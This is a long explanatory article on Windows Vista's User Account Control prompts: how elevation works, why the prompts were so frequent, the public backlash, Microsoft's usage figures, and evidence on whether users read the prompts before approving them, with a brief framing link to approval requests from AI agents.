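# Windows Vista's User Account Control prompts, their redesign, and limits on approval requests from AI agents

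## What is a User Account Control prompt, and what happens when one appears?

User Account Control (UAC) is a set of features in Microsoft Windows that runs programs with limited rights until the user approves more. Microsoft introduced it in Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007. Most people knew UAC only by its elevation prompt, a dialog on a dimmed screen that asked them to allow or refuse a program permission to make changes affecting the whole computer. Many users resented how often the prompts appeared, and Microsoft reduced their number in the next version, Windows 7. AI agents are AI models that run commands, edit files or send messages for someone. Their developers now face a similar choice about how often to ask for a person's approval.

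### Accounts and the rights of programs

In Windows, what a program may do depends mainly on who is running it. When a user logs on, Windows creates an access token, which records the user's identity, group memberships and privileges. Each program the user starts inherits this token, and Windows checks it against the permissions on a file or setting before allowing access. A spreadsheet, a game and a virus from an email attachment therefore all have the rights of the person who opened them, regardless of what each one needs.

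How much harm the virus can then do depends on whether the account has administrator rights, which allow changes to the whole computer, including system files, security settings and other users' data. A standard user is an account or program without these rights. According to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*, a guide for IT departments, a standard user can join a wireless network, change the display settings, burn a disc or choose a new password, but needs administrator rights to install a program, add a device driver, open the firewall settings or create another account.

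The principle of least privilege holds that a person or program should have only the rights needed for the task at hand. Under this principle, people read email as standard users, so that malware arriving by email cannot turn off the antivirus software or reach other people's files on the same machine. Few Windows users worked this way before Vista. Windows 95 and 98 had no security model for separate users, and the Windows XP setup program made every account an administrator by default. Developers therefore assumed that users had full access, and many programs failed without it. Johansson, a security engineer, wrote in his magazine column *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* that over 90 percent of Windows users ran with administrator rights. He had worked as a standard user on Windows XP and found it extremely painful, since a standard user could not, for example, change a laptop's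 time zone while travelling.

A careful person could keep one account for daily work and another for administration, but this tended to fail. Switching takes effort, and people who have switched to the administrator account forget to switch back or decide it is not worth the trouble, as Allen (2007) explained in *Windows Vista Application Development Requirements for User Account Control Compatibility*, a Microsoft white paper for software developers.

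### Two tokens at logon

Vista gave a computer's owner both standard user and administrator rights in a single account. The first account on a new Vista machine was a Protected Administrator, which could use administrator rights but ran programs without them until the user approved. Microsoft's technical documents also call this arrangement Admin Approval Mode. Accounts added later were standard users by default.

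When a Protected Administrator logs on, Windows creates two tokens: one with full administrator rights, and a filtered copy that keeps only five minor privileges, such as shutting down the machine and changing the time zone. The filtered copy still lists the user as a member of the Administrators group, but Windows marks the membership so that it can be used only to deny access. Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explained why the entry is kept in his June 2007 article *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*. Some files have a rule that denies access to administrators but allows another group to which the user also belongs. If the filtered token omitted the Administrators group, the denial would not apply, and the user could open a file with the filtered token that they could not open with the full one.

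Windows then starts the desktop with the filtered token. Programs inherit the token of whatever started them, so everything the user opens from the desktop runs as a standard user. Windows uses the full token only when it gives a program administrator rights, which Microsoft calls elevation.

### From double-click to dialog

Suppose the owner of a Vista computer downloads an installer named Setup.exe and double-clicks it. Installers nearly always need administrator rights, because they write to the Program Files folder and to the system-wide part of the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Explorer, the program that draws the desktop and file windows, sends the request to start Setup.exe. Before running the file, Windows checks whether it needs more rights than Explorer can pass on.

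A program written for Vista specifies the level of rights it needs in its manifest, a block of structured text inside the program file. The entry for this has three possible values. With "asInvoker", the program runs with the rights of whatever started it, as the text editor Notepad does. With "highestAvailable", it runs with the most rights the user's account can provide, as the registry editor does. The third value, "requireAdministrator", always leads to an elevation request.

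Older installers have no such entry, so Windows has to detect them in other ways. It looks in the file's name and version details for words such as "setup", "install" and "update", and scans the file for byte sequences typical of common installation tools. It also checks a database of older programs with known compatibility problems. This detection applies only to 32-bit programs whose manifest does not give a level, so a developer could avoid it by adding the entry.

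If the checks show that Setup.exe needs administrator rights, the ordinary attempt to start it fails with an error code meaning "elevation required". This code causes the Windows function that made the attempt to call the Application Information Service, a background service that runs with the system's own rights. The service rechecks the requested level of rights, along with any policy set by a company's IT department, and launches Consent.exe, a small program that shows the user the prompt.

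If the user approves, the service starts Setup.exe with the full administrator token. If the user refuses, Windows returns an "access denied" error to the program that tried to start the installer, and the installation does not begin.

An approval covers one process, which is a single running copy of a program. Other programs cannot use its token, although any program that Setup.exe starts will normally inherit it without another prompt. Vista had no list of exceptions for trusted programs, so a program that needs administrator rights brings up a new prompt every time it starts. A user who clicks Continue to install a game gives the installer full rights over the whole computer, not just the game's files, for as long as it runs.

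People often found it odd that Windows asked them to confirm something they had just done themselves. According to Allen's paper, Explorer runs with standard rights, and any other program with standard rights can send keystrokes to it. Windows therefore cannot reliably distinguish a user's double-click from one simulated by malware. The prompt gets a second confirmation in a place the malware cannot reach.

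Some requests don't interrupt the user immediately. If a download finishes in the background and its installer starts while the user is reading email, the prompt waits as a blinking item on the taskbar. Vista also blocks programs that request elevation during logon, because otherwise some people would have to answer a prompt each time they logged on. It shows an icon from which the user can start the blocked programs later.

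### The secure desktop and the two kinds of prompt

Before showing the dialog, Consent.exe takes a picture of the screen and fades it. It then switches to a separate desktop that only the system can access and shows the faded picture there as the background. Microsoft calls this the secure desktop, and it works like the one on which Windows displays the logon dialog. According to Russinovich's 2009 article *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, the main reason for the switch is that a malicious program on the ordinary desktop could draw over the publisher's name in the dialog and make its own request look like one from Microsoft.

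A Protected Administrator gets a consent prompt, with Continue and Cancel buttons. A standard user gets a credential prompt, which requires an administrator account's password. Microsoft calls this second kind of approval "over the shoulder" because the person typing the password is usually someone else, such as a parent or a member of the IT staff. The credential prompt can therefore bring in a second person's judgment, unless the standard user also knows the password. With a consent prompt, the person who wants to run the program also approves it.

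Forged credential prompts are also more dangerous than forged consent prompts. The secure desktop prevents a program from altering a real prompt, but malware can still draw an imitation of the whole dimmed screen on the ordinary desktop. Clicking Continue on a fake consent prompt does not elevate anything, but a fake credential prompt can collect an administrator's password. Russinovich therefore strongly discouraged companies from using credential prompts. He advised security-conscious people at home to change a setting so that Windows required Ctrl+Alt+Delete before the password, since malware can neither intercept nor simulate that key combination.

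A program elevated by password runs in the administrator's account, separate from the standard user's files and settings. A program elevated by consent stays in the same account as everything else the user is running, so malware there has more opportunities to interfere with it. Johansson therefore ranked consent prompts as "good" and elevation from a standard account to a separate administrator account as "better". He preferred most of all to work as a standard user and switch to another account for administration, without using elevation prompts, though he acknowledged that this was the most complicated arrangement.

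### What the dialog shows and what it leaves out

The dialog identifies the program that will receive administrator rights. If the program has a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that lets Windows verify who published a file, the dialog shows the program's icon, its description and the publisher's name. For an unsigned program, it shows a generic icon, the file name and the words "Unidentified Publisher". A Details button shows the command line, the text instruction that will start the program.

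A coloured stripe on the prompt shows what kind of publisher the program comes from. In Russinovich's account of Vista, the stripe is blue for Windows components, grey for programs signed by another company and orange for unsigned programs. The Vista guide calls the last colour yellow and adds red for programs that come from a blocked publisher or are forbidden by company policy. In current versions of Windows, according to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, Windows components and programs from verified publishers now share a grey background, unsigned or untrusted programs have a yellow one, and the buttons read Yes and No.

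All of this information is about where the program comes from. As Russinovich pointed out in 2007, it does not show what the program will do after elevation. Windows does not have that information either. It can read the program's manifest, which gives the level of rights required but does not list the changes the program will make. A user who wants to judge the request has to infer the program's behaviour from its name, its publisher and the action that brought up the prompt.

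Even the question of origin can have a misleading answer. Russinovich's 2009 article described several ways in which malware already running with standard rights could exploit the dialog:

- It could wait for the user to start an unsigned Setup.exe and replace the file with a malicious one of the same name. The dialog would look identical.
- It could leave the main program untouched and replace one of the code libraries that the program loads from the same folder. The dialog does not list these libraries.
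- It could copy a genuine, signed program to a folder called "ProgramFiles", without the space in the real folder's name, and put its own libraries beside it. The publisher's name would be correct, and only a user who opened the details and read the path closely would notice.

In the second and third cases, a user could read everything visible in the dialog, see nothing wrong, and still give an attacker control of the computer. Careful reading protects against programs the user does not recognise or did not mean to start, but it is much less effective against malware that attaches itself to a program the user wants.

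### A convenience and not a security boundary

Microsoft had acknowledged these weaknesses early. In Microsoft's *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, a February 2007 blog post, Russinovich defined a security boundary as a wall that code and data cannot pass unless a security policy authorizes it. Such a wall stands between separate user accounts in separate logon sessions, and a way through it is a security bug in Windows. He wrote that elevation creates no new boundary, so a way around it is not a security bug, however easy the method. In his June article, he called elevations "conveniences and not security boundaries".

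Early on, the Vista team wanted an impermeable barrier between standard and elevated programs on the same desktop. By Russinovich's later account, the team gave this up for usability and compatibility with existing software. People expect the settings and extensions they have installed to work in elevated programs too, so both kinds of program read the same personal section of the registry. Malware with standard rights can write to that section and register an extension that loads when an elevated program displays an ordinary "open file" window. Separating the two kinds of program would have stopped this attack but broken many programs that people used.

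Russinovich argued that elevation was convenient because, without it, most people would switch to an administrator account once and never switch back. With it, they could work as standard users and gain more rights briefly when needed. The larger aim, according to the February post, was "a world where everyone runs as standard user by default", with all software written on that assumption. Even administrators now ran programs with limited rights. If a program needlessly required more, its developer could expect customers to see errors or prompts, and so had a reason to rewrite it. Johansson described the hope that developers would fix their programs, prompts would then become rarer, and users would consider the remaining ones more carefully, though he added "or so the theory goes".

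Microsoft did not present this purpose consistently. Johansson criticised Microsoft's own *Windows Vista Security Guide* for treating UAC as the primary technology against malware, because he thought UAC was never designed to stop malware. The Vista guide for IT departments said the prompt "ensures that no malicious application can silently install". Russinovich conceded in 2009 that the consent prompt "looks and smells like a security feature", and that the separate desktop seemed to confirm that impression.

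The prompts did have some security value. They alerted people when a program was trying to change the system and let them decline. Much of the malware of the time was also written to run with administrator rights and did not work properly without them. But an attacker who planned for UAC could hijack an elevation or provoke a convincing one, and many attackers didn't need administrator rights, because a program with standard rights can read, copy and delete the user's own documents and set itself to start at every logon without triggering a prompt.

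The same ambiguity persists in current versions of Windows. Microsoft's *User Account Control settings*, a help page for the public, says UAC is designed to prevent unauthorized changes to Windows. But Microsoft's criteria for issuing security updates, last revised in May 2026, list UAC among the features that add some protection without being a robust defence, and by default Microsoft does not issue security updates for ways around them. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a newer, stricter mode in which an approved program runs in a hidden, separate account, which closes off the shared settings that malware could exploit. That page calls the mode a new security boundary. But *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, posted by Brink on a user forum, reproduces more recent wording that says the feature "isn't classified as a formal security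 boundary". The feature is off by default, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026).

### Approval rate and habituation

The protection a prompt gives depends on the person who answers it. The simplest measure of users' answers is the approval rate, the share of prompts they allow. Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Users who are habituated to prompts approve them without reading. In the 2008 post *User Account Control*, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of core Windows development, raised the concern that the large number of prompts had led users to respond "out of habit".

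A high approval rate does not prove habituation. Most people who start an installer want to install something, so even a user who read every prompt carefully would approve most of them. Distinguishing habituation from careful approval requires knowing what people noticed before they clicked, or how they respond to requests they should refuse.

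## Why did Vista ask so often, and how often was it?

When Vista came out, many programs requested administrator rights, often without good reason, because their developers had written them for computers on which almost everyone was an administrator. Parts of Windows also requested these rights unnecessarily. Microsoft removed many prompts before release, but users and reviewers resented the ones that remained, and Apple mocked them on television. Microsoft's figures suggest that prompts became less frequent over the following year and a half, though the size of the drop is somewhat uncertain.

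### Where the prompts came from

Many older programs saved everything in locations shared by all users, where a standard user cannot write. Russinovich explained that an installer should put a program's files in the Program Files folder and its shared settings in the system-wide part of the registry, but that the program should then save each person's data and preferences in that person's own folders and registry entries. The mistake had no visible effect on a computer whose only user was an administrator, so developers had little reason to correct it.

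According to Fathi, 75 percent of machines outside companies and homes with parental controls had a single account with full administrator rights. Companies commonly gave employees standard accounts and left administration to a few IT staff, but the owner of a home computer both used and administered it, so had to answer every prompt.

Windows itself caused about 40 percent of all prompts. Schneier's April 2006 blog post, *Microsoft Vista's Endless Security Warnings*, included a notorious example from a test version. It quoted the reviewer Paul Thurrott, who had installed Firefox and then dragged its desktop shortcut and setup file to the Recycle Bin. Windows showed him a dialog saying that he did not have permission, with a Continue button, and then a second one requesting permission for a "File Operation".

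Deleting a desktop shortcut could bring up a prompt because some installers put their shortcuts in a shared folder that most owners did not know existed. Shortcuts in this folder appeared on the desktop of every account on the computer, including accounts added later. Deleting one therefore changed other people's desktops, which required administrator rights. The request made no sense on a computer with only one user. Other Windows components requested administrator rights too early. Several Control Panel pages, including the one for the firewall, brought up a prompt as soon as the user opened them, even just to look at a setting.

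Some prompts also followed older warnings. Since a 2004 update to Windows XP, Internet Explorer had displayed its own dialog before running a program from the internet. In Vista, a person who downloaded an installer often had to answer this dialog and then immediately answer the elevation prompt. The two dialogs had different purposes, but the user had made only one decision, to install the program.

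Because Vista did not remember approvals, testers asked why they could not let trusted Windows programs run with administrator rights without a prompt. The UAC team's reason, according to Hiskey's June 2006 post *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1*, was that malware could give a trusted program harmful instructions. If a user exempted the Microsoft Management Console, a general administration tool, malware with standard rights could start it and have it create a new administrator account. If the user exempted the formatting program, malware could use it to erase a disk.

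### What Microsoft did before release

Hiskey, who led the UAC team's program management, acknowledged the testers' complaints. "There are simply too many elevations," he wrote. The team had expected many prompts while people set up their computers and then, usually after a few days, only occasional ones for things like installing new software, but the test versions did not behave that way. He called reducing the prompts the team's main job until Release Candidate 1 (RC1), a nearly finished version due later that year, and warned that people who found UAC too annoying would turn it off.

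As part of the work, Microsoft audited the operations that required administrator rights and found many that it could safely open to standard users. In Windows XP, for example, changing the time zone required the same privilege as changing the system clock. Security protocols rely on the clock, but the time zone only affects how the time is displayed, so Vista gave the time zone its own privilege and granted it to all users.

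In RC1, a standard user could install all critical software updates without a prompt, but still needed approval to install only some of them or to remove one. Malware could also install the full set without a prompt, but doing so would only make the computer safer.

Other changes addressed prompts that had irritated testers. According to Alex Heaton of Microsoft's Windows Vista security group, RC1 no longer prompted administrators when they deleted shortcuts from the shared desktop, copied files to a newly formatted drive, or opened the firewall page and several others in the Control Panel. Creating a network connection or attaching an unknown device brought up fewer prompts. RC1 also began blocking elevation requests during logon and showing requests that arose in the background as a blinking taskbar item.

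Programs that saved data in the wrong place needed a different remedy. Under standard rights, such a program would fail, and its owner would have to start it as an administrator and answer a prompt every time. To avoid this, when an older program tried to change a file in a protected folder without the rights to do so, Vista made the change in a private folder belonging to the user. In Russinovich's example, a program that tried to create C:\Windows\Application.ini on his computer actually created C:\Users\Markruss\AppData\Local\VirtualStore\Windows\Application.ini. When the program later read the file, Windows looked in the private folder first and used the shared one only if it found nothing there, so the program worked as before. Windows treated much of the registry in the same way.

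Microsoft excluded program files from the redirection because a program that updated itself from a standard account would otherwise have created a private copy that an administrator's updater could not detect. It also limited the redirection to 32-bit programs that ran without administrator rights and had no manifest written for Vista. Developers who updated a program for Vista therefore lost the redirection and had to make the program save data in the right place.

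Some programs needed individual compatibility fixes, which Microsoft calls shims. A shim changes the information Windows returns to a particular program. One shim made Windows report the user as an administrator to programs that refused to run otherwise, although they did nothing that required those rights. Another reported that a shared file had been deleted when it was still there. By June 2006 Microsoft had applied shims to a popular webcam program and to the updater for its own Messenger program, both of which had requested elevation at every logon. The team studied data from test machines every week to find the programs that caused the most prompts. For programs that shims could not fix, it gave developers guidance, a diagnostic tool and the use of a travelling test laboratory.

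Heaton reported that, after these changes, people using RC1 received no prompts "most times that they use Windows Vista". In the first several months after Vista's release, however, half of all sessions included at least one prompt.

### The backlash

Critics objected to the prompts well before Vista's release. Thurrott called the feature the most annoying Microsoft had ever added to any product. The programmer Jeff Atwood repeated Thurrott's criticism in Coding Horror's *Windows Vista* and called it his biggest concern about the new system. Schneier, a security specialist, argued that people would stop reading such frequent warnings, which would then protect Microsoft more than its customers. If malware damaged a computer, the company could say that the user had given permission.

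Business analysts and competitors repeated the complaint. Hines (2007), in *Symantec*, reported that Andrew Jaquith of the research firm Yankee Group had suggested in May 2006 that some companies might delay buying Vista until Microsoft improved UAC. By January 2007 Jaquith thought the improvements were very good but expected Microsoft would have to do more, because even rare interruptions would be unfamiliar to most users. A vice president of the antivirus company Symantec said that customers found UAC "pretty noisy" and that people were turning it off. Symantec had a commercial interest in saying so, because it planned to sell software to manage the prompts.

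Apple brought the subject to a much larger audience with its television advertisement "Security", which first aired on 5 February 2007, according to MacRumors' *New 'Security' Get-a-Mac Ad Targets Vista* (2007). An actor playing a PC stands in front of a bodyguard in dark glasses and a suit, who keeps interrupting the conversation with "Cancel or allow". When the PC explains why he needs the guard, the guard says the PC is pointing out Vista's flaws and asks him to cancel or allow that too, according to The Mac Observer's *New Apple Ad Takes a Harder Swing at Vista*. The PC says he could turn the guard off, but then he would get no warnings at all.

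The joke matched what many new owners reported. *New in Vista* (2007), a blog post written after a few days' use, praised the system's looks, speed and stability but called the prompts "ridiculous", especially those about things the user had just clicked on. The writer feared that most people would turn UAC off before Microsoft could improve it. In *Windows Vista Diary*, a column for the trade publication InformationWeek, Wolfe (2007) wanted graded alerts instead of a simple choice between allowing and refusing. He also thought the argument over prompts obscured Vista's real security improvements, such as its stronger firewall and disk encryption. A July news agency story, which the security researcher Steven Bellovin quoted on a Columbia University (2007) web page, still listed UAC among the most common annoyances for people who had moved to Vista.

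Some people at Microsoft thought the complaints were exaggerated. In *Windows Vista and UAC prompts*, Urs relayed his colleague Michael Howard's account of a February 2007 conversation. An acquaintance had told Howard that the prompts appeared "all the time", but the only example the acquaintance could give was at logon, when Vista suppresses them. Howard saw about two a day and attributed even those to his unusually technical work. Urs had often heard similar complaints and found that people couldn't support those either when he asked for details.

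However, people who cannot name the last program that asked for permission may still have had to respond to its prompt. In comments collected by Microsoft's feedback panel, users objected more to having to confirm what they had just told the computer to do than to particular prompts. One found it aggravating to approve "every little thing". Another disliked the constant questions but was glad that they made the children ask for a password.

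The reputation lasted as long as Vista did. In October 2009, *Ballmer Blames the Failure of Windows Vista on Security* (Schneier, 2009) discussed Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer's explanation for Vista's poor reception. Schneier thought the warnings had almost always been false alarms, so people suffered no harm when they ignored them and came to see them only as an annoyance.

### Annoyance as pressure on developers

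In April 2008 David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had helped design UAC, told an audience at the RSA security conference, "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users," and added that he was serious. According to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008), he explained that Microsoft wanted people to stop working as administrators and wanted software companies to stop selling programs that required administrator rights. He said that changing the habits of a whole industry required "a heavy hammer". Software companies would feel the pressure through their customers, who could complain or buy something else if a program kept bringing up prompts.

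This account is hard to reconcile with some of what Microsoft staff had written earlier. Hiskey had treated the number of prompts as a failing to correct, and Johansson denied that UAC was deliberately designed to be the most annoying feature in the history of Windows. Cross was also speaking in retrospect, to a professional audience, and may have put it strongly for effect. The statements are compatible if the aim was to make only needless requests for administrator rights unpleasant. Microsoft had good reason to remove prompts that taught developers nothing, and Hiskey's team removed many of them.

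Even so, the strategy justified only some of the prompts. An installer needs administrator rights, so rewriting it would not normally have removed the prompt. Nor could outside companies fix the 40 percent of prompts that came from Windows. OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control* described UAC as a way to put pressure on Microsoft's own programmers too. Fathi reported that far fewer Windows components had full access to the system as a result, but customers had to put up with the prompts while Microsoft fixed Windows.

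Redirection and shims also weakened the pressure on developers to rewrite old programs. When these measures kept a program working, its users weren't bothered and its developer heard no complaints. Microsoft had to choose between making old programs work on the day people bought Vista and letting them annoy users enough that developers would rewrite them, and it did some of each.

### What Microsoft measured

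Microsoft collected anonymous usage data from Windows users who agreed to send it. A session lasts from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours. Fathi published the main results in October 2008, and Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) gives the figures on how many people kept UAC on. The table below refers to Service Pack 1, the first major update to Vista, which was released in early 2008.

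| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% (first several months) | 33% (Service Pack 1) | Fathi |
| Programs causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 (August 2008) | Fathi |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts | 17 (original Vista) | 29 (Service Pack 1) | Fathi |
| Consumer sessions with UAC switched on | 84% | 88% (October to December 2007) | Microsoft |

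Fathi and Cross both concluded that developers had changed their software. Every trend in the table is consistent with that, and they are probably right, but the figures also reflect other changes.

The age of the computers is the most important of these. People install programs and adjust settings most often when a machine is new. In early 2007 every copy of Vista was new. By August 2008 many had been in use for a year or more, so the share of sessions with a prompt would have fallen even if no developer had changed anything. Fathi acknowledged this effect but did not estimate its size. He also did not compare machines of the same age in 2007 and 2008, which would have separated the effect of age from that of developers' changes.

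The share of sessions with prompts fell from 50 to 33 percent, but the total number of prompts could have fallen by much more or much less than a third, because a session with one prompt counts the same as a session with twenty. For example, if two people each see prompts in 10 of 30 sessions, the share is 33 percent for both, even if one gets a single prompt in each of those sessions and answers 10 in total while the other gets eight and answers 80.

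Fathi did not say whether he counted sessions with UAC switched off, which cannot contain a prompt. If he did, and UAC was on in 88 percent of sessions, then about 37.5 percent of sessions with UAC on had a prompt.

There is also little sign that prompts kept becoming less frequent during 2008. In April, Cross said 66 percent of sessions had no prompts and that this share would keep growing, but Fathi's figure six months later was practically the same. The two men may have been using the same data, or the improvement may have slowed once the prompts that were easiest to eliminate were gone.

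The count of programs fell by 78 percent, the largest change and the hardest to interpret. Fathi gave the earlier count, 775,312, when describing the first several months after Vista became available. But Techgage, a technology site, read his chart as showing that the count halved when the test period ended and again between the launch and his post. Two halvings would reduce 775,312 to about 194,000, not far above the later count. The higher figure may therefore come from the test period, when many programs had not yet been adapted and testers were trying out all kinds of software.

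The two totals may also be counts of different things. Fathi called the first "unique applications" and the second "applications and tasks", though the caption of his chart used the broader description for both. He counted an installer separately from the program it installed. People run more installers on a new computer than on an old one, so this total would also fall as computers aged, even if the software didn't improve. A larger sample of people will run a greater variety of programs, so if the sample grew as Vista spread, the fall in the total understates the real improvement.

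Most of the programs in the count can have contributed very little to the annoyance. Digital Trends' *Windows Vista UAC Meant To Annoy Users* reported Cross as saying that ten programs, some of them Microsoft's, had caused 80 percent of the prompts. If that was true when the count stood at 775,312, all the other programs together caused only 20 percent. Stopping a few of the ten from requesting administrator rights would have removed more prompts than stopping hundreds of thousands of the others.

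This also helps explain why Microsoft, in its post about UAC being switched on, called frequent prompting a "long tail" problem. A few programs produced most of the prompts, while a huge number of others each affected a few people. Someone who depended on one of those obscure programs every day could still see frequent prompts, even though the program added little to the total.

The ranking of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts gives somewhat better evidence that other companies improved their software. Their programs fell from 33 places to 21, while Windows rose from 17 to 29. Windows did not necessarily become worse, since Service Pack 1 removed some of its prompts, including ones for copying files. Fathi attributed the shift to other developers reducing their prompts faster. The ranking does not depend much on how many different programs the sample ran, but it could still have shifted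 as machines aged if the programs that dropped out were mainly ones people needed during set-up.

Developers did not deserve all the credit when programs stopped prompting, because Microsoft patched some programs from outside. The writer who made the "long tail" remark said he spent a significant part of his life writing shims so that programs no longer required administrator rights. Microsoft's data did not distinguish programs patched this way from those their own developers had repaired.

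### How many people turned UAC off

Microsoft examined nine million sessions from the last three months of 2007, leaving out test versions of Vista and computers on its own corporate network, and found UAC on in 88 percent of consumer sessions. Microsoft gave this figure in reply to the editor of *Maximum PC*, who had written that UAC was so annoying that "most users turn it off after mere moments", a claim that was wrong by a wide margin, at least for the people in the sample.

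Cross later cited the same percentage at the RSA conference, where reporters took it to mean 88 percent of users. But the figure counted sessions, so someone who turned a computer on three times a day counted three times as much as someone who did so once. The share of people who kept UAC on could have been higher or lower than 88 percent, because those who volunteered to send data may have differed from everyone else in how much they used their computers and how likely they were to turn UAC off. The share would be higher if enthusiasts used their computers more and were also more likely to turn UAC off, but lower if enthusiasts were less willing to send data to Microsoft.

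Not all of the remaining 12 percent had rejected the feature. Johansson complained that some large retailers sold computers with UAC already disabled, so some owners had never seen a prompt. Many people who left UAC on may also have disliked it, since Fathi admitted that the setting was hard to find. The figure is good evidence that most people put up with the prompts, but it does little to show that they were content with them.

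### Why most sessions were quiet and many users felt besieged

Users could easily get through a session without seeing a prompt. eWeek's *Vista Chattiness Is in the Eye (Ear?) of the Beholder* pointed out that sending email, changing the wallpaper and opening ordinary programs did not require administrator rights. Reading messages and browsing the web, which is all many people do in a session, did not trigger prompts either. Cross could therefore say that most users saw no prompts on a typical day.

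Vista's prompts were most frequent while people were forming their opinion. Microsoft warned in its documentation that users might see more prompts at first, while they configured the system, and far fewer later. Johansson thought that much of the advice to disable UAC was based on this initial experience, and that someone who tried it on a computer already set up would find it unintrusive. Reviewers, who told their readers what to expect, saw especially many prompts because their work consists largely of installing a new system, adding programs and exploring the settings.

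Prompts were also most disruptive for people whose everyday software needed administrator rights. One reader of Hiskey's post used Visual Basic 6, an old programming tool that needed elevation to work properly. The prompt took two or three seconds to appear and made the screen flicker, so the reader turned UAC off. Steve Snider, the head of a security company in Cincinnati, told CRN that UAC caused few problems for office workers near their IT staff, but more for employees who had to install and update programs on the road.

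Vista sessions that had any prompts often had several. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a later Microsoft test in which people used an early version of Windows 7 with the equivalent of Vista's setting. They had more than two prompts, enough to irritate people, in one session out of every 6.7, or 15 percent. If Vista's sessions followed a similar pattern, nearly half of the 33 percent with any prompt had at least three. The comparison is rough, since the software and the people were different, but it suggests that a user with one session a day would have had an irritating one about once a week.

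Even if prompts had been spread evenly, almost everyone would have seen at least one in a given week, although most sessions would have had none. If a person had one session a day, each with a one-in-three chance of including a prompt, only about 6 percent of weeks would pass without one.

Microsoft's count also left out dialogs that were not elevation prompts, such as Internet Explorer's warning before a download and the "access denied" dialog that Thurrott met before the real prompt. To the user, they were all questions from Windows that delayed the same task. Each elevation prompt also dimmed the entire screen and stopped all other work until the user answered, which made it far more noticeable than an ordinary dialog. Two a day, which Howard thought negligible, could seem like a lot to someone who had expected none.

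## Did people read the prompts before approving them?

Some people did, but many approved prompts without reading them or without understanding what they were asked. In Microsoft's usage data, users approved about nine prompts in ten, but either careful or careless users could produce that rate. A small study at the University of British Columbia provides better evidence. Researchers showed people fake prompts, and most people approved one that had nothing to do with their task. Nearly everyone approved one that appeared while they were installing a program.

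### Microsoft's figures

According to Fathi, consumers with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of prompts in the original version of Vista and 91 percent in Service Pack 1. He found these figures worrying and wrote that some people did not read the prompts, so the prompts only annoyed them.

Six months earlier, Cross had drawn a more favourable conclusion from similar data. According to Digital Trends, he told the RSA conference that users cancelled 7 percent of prompts, which he took as a sign that they were not just clicking yes automatically. That implies an approval rate of about 93 percent, slightly higher than either of Fathi's figures. They may have counted different groups, since Fathi's figures covered only consumers with administrator accounts and Cross spoke of prompts in general.

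Cross's figure refutes the claim that everybody approved everything. It gives little information about how carefully people approved the other 93 percent of prompts, and an average can also hide large differences between users. If 14 percent of prompts went to people who cancelled half of them, and everyone else approved every prompt, the overall cancellation rate would still be 7 percent. A busy person may also cancel an unexpected prompt without reading it, just to get back to work.

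Microsoft and other companies had removed many of the prompts by the time of Service Pack 1, which could explain the rise in the approval rate from 89 to 91 percent. If people had often refused the removed prompts, for example because a program kept requesting administrator rights for no obvious reason, the rate would have risen even if people were as careful as before.

In one Microsoft laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a Vista dialog, and some did not remember seeing one at all. When Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7, 83 percent could explain why the dialog had appeared. Participants liked the new dialogs because they were simple, made verified publishers stand out, showed where a file came from and asked a meaningful question.

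The 13 percent figure is better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because people who cannot remember a dialog are unlikely to have thought hard about it. But it does not distinguish people who ignored the text from people who read it and did not understand it. Fathi admitted that Vista's dialogs were hard to decipher, and the improvement with new designs suggests that the dialogs caused much of the problem.

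The new designs may have done less well in everyday use, because the participants had not seen them before and people tend to pay more attention to unfamiliar things. Fathi did not give the number of participants, or report whether those who could explain a dialog were better at refusing a harmful request.

### What a careful user's approval rate would look like

Suppose one elevation request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 10,000 requests, 10 would be harmful and 9,990 harmless. The table shows how four imaginary users might answer them.

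| User | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 9,990 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Cautious user, who refuses anything unfamiliar | 9,000 | 0 | 90% |
| Inattentive user, who clicks Continue nine times in ten without reading | 8,991 | 9 | 90% |
| User who approves everything | 9,990 | 10 | 100% |

The cautious user and the inattentive user have the same approval rate, close to the one Microsoft measured, but the cautious user stops all ten harmful programs while the inattentive user lets in nine of them. The perfect judge's approval rate is higher than theirs and only a tenth of a percentage point below that of the user who approves everything.

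The general relationship is:

approval rate = (1 − h) × a + h × b

Here h is the share of requests that are harmful, a is the share of harmless requests that the user approves, and b is the share of harmful requests that the user approves. The protection a prompt gives depends on b. But when h is very small, the approval rate depends almost entirely on a. With h at 0.001, a user who went from refusing every harmful request to approving every one would raise the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Fathi reported a rise of 2 points, so if h was that small, nearly all of the rise must have come from harmless requests.

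Fathi did not estimate h. If users had judged every request correctly, a 90 percent approval rate would mean that one request in ten was harmful. That is hard to believe, since according to Cross most prompts came from ten programs, some of them Microsoft's.

UAC showed a prompt whether or not the program was safe, so an approval wasn't necessarily a mistake. An approval rate would be more informative for a warning that appeared only when the computer had detected something dangerous, because every approval would then be a mistake. To learn whether people could use UAC prompts to stop harmful programs, researchers had to measure b directly by showing people requests they should refuse.

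### The British Columbia study

*Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010) reports a study of 45 people using their own laptops, 30 with Vista and 15 with Windows 7. The participants carried out realistic tasks that triggered UAC prompts, and the researchers then interviewed them about their responses.

Nine of the 45 participants (20 percent) had disabled UAC, compared with 12 percent of sessions in Microsoft's data, though in such a small sample the difference could be due to chance.

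The other 36 received a fake prompt unrelated to what they were doing. Twenty-two approved it, 12 cancelled it and two did not notice it. The researchers also showed 35 participants a fake prompt during an installation the participants had started, and 33 approved it.

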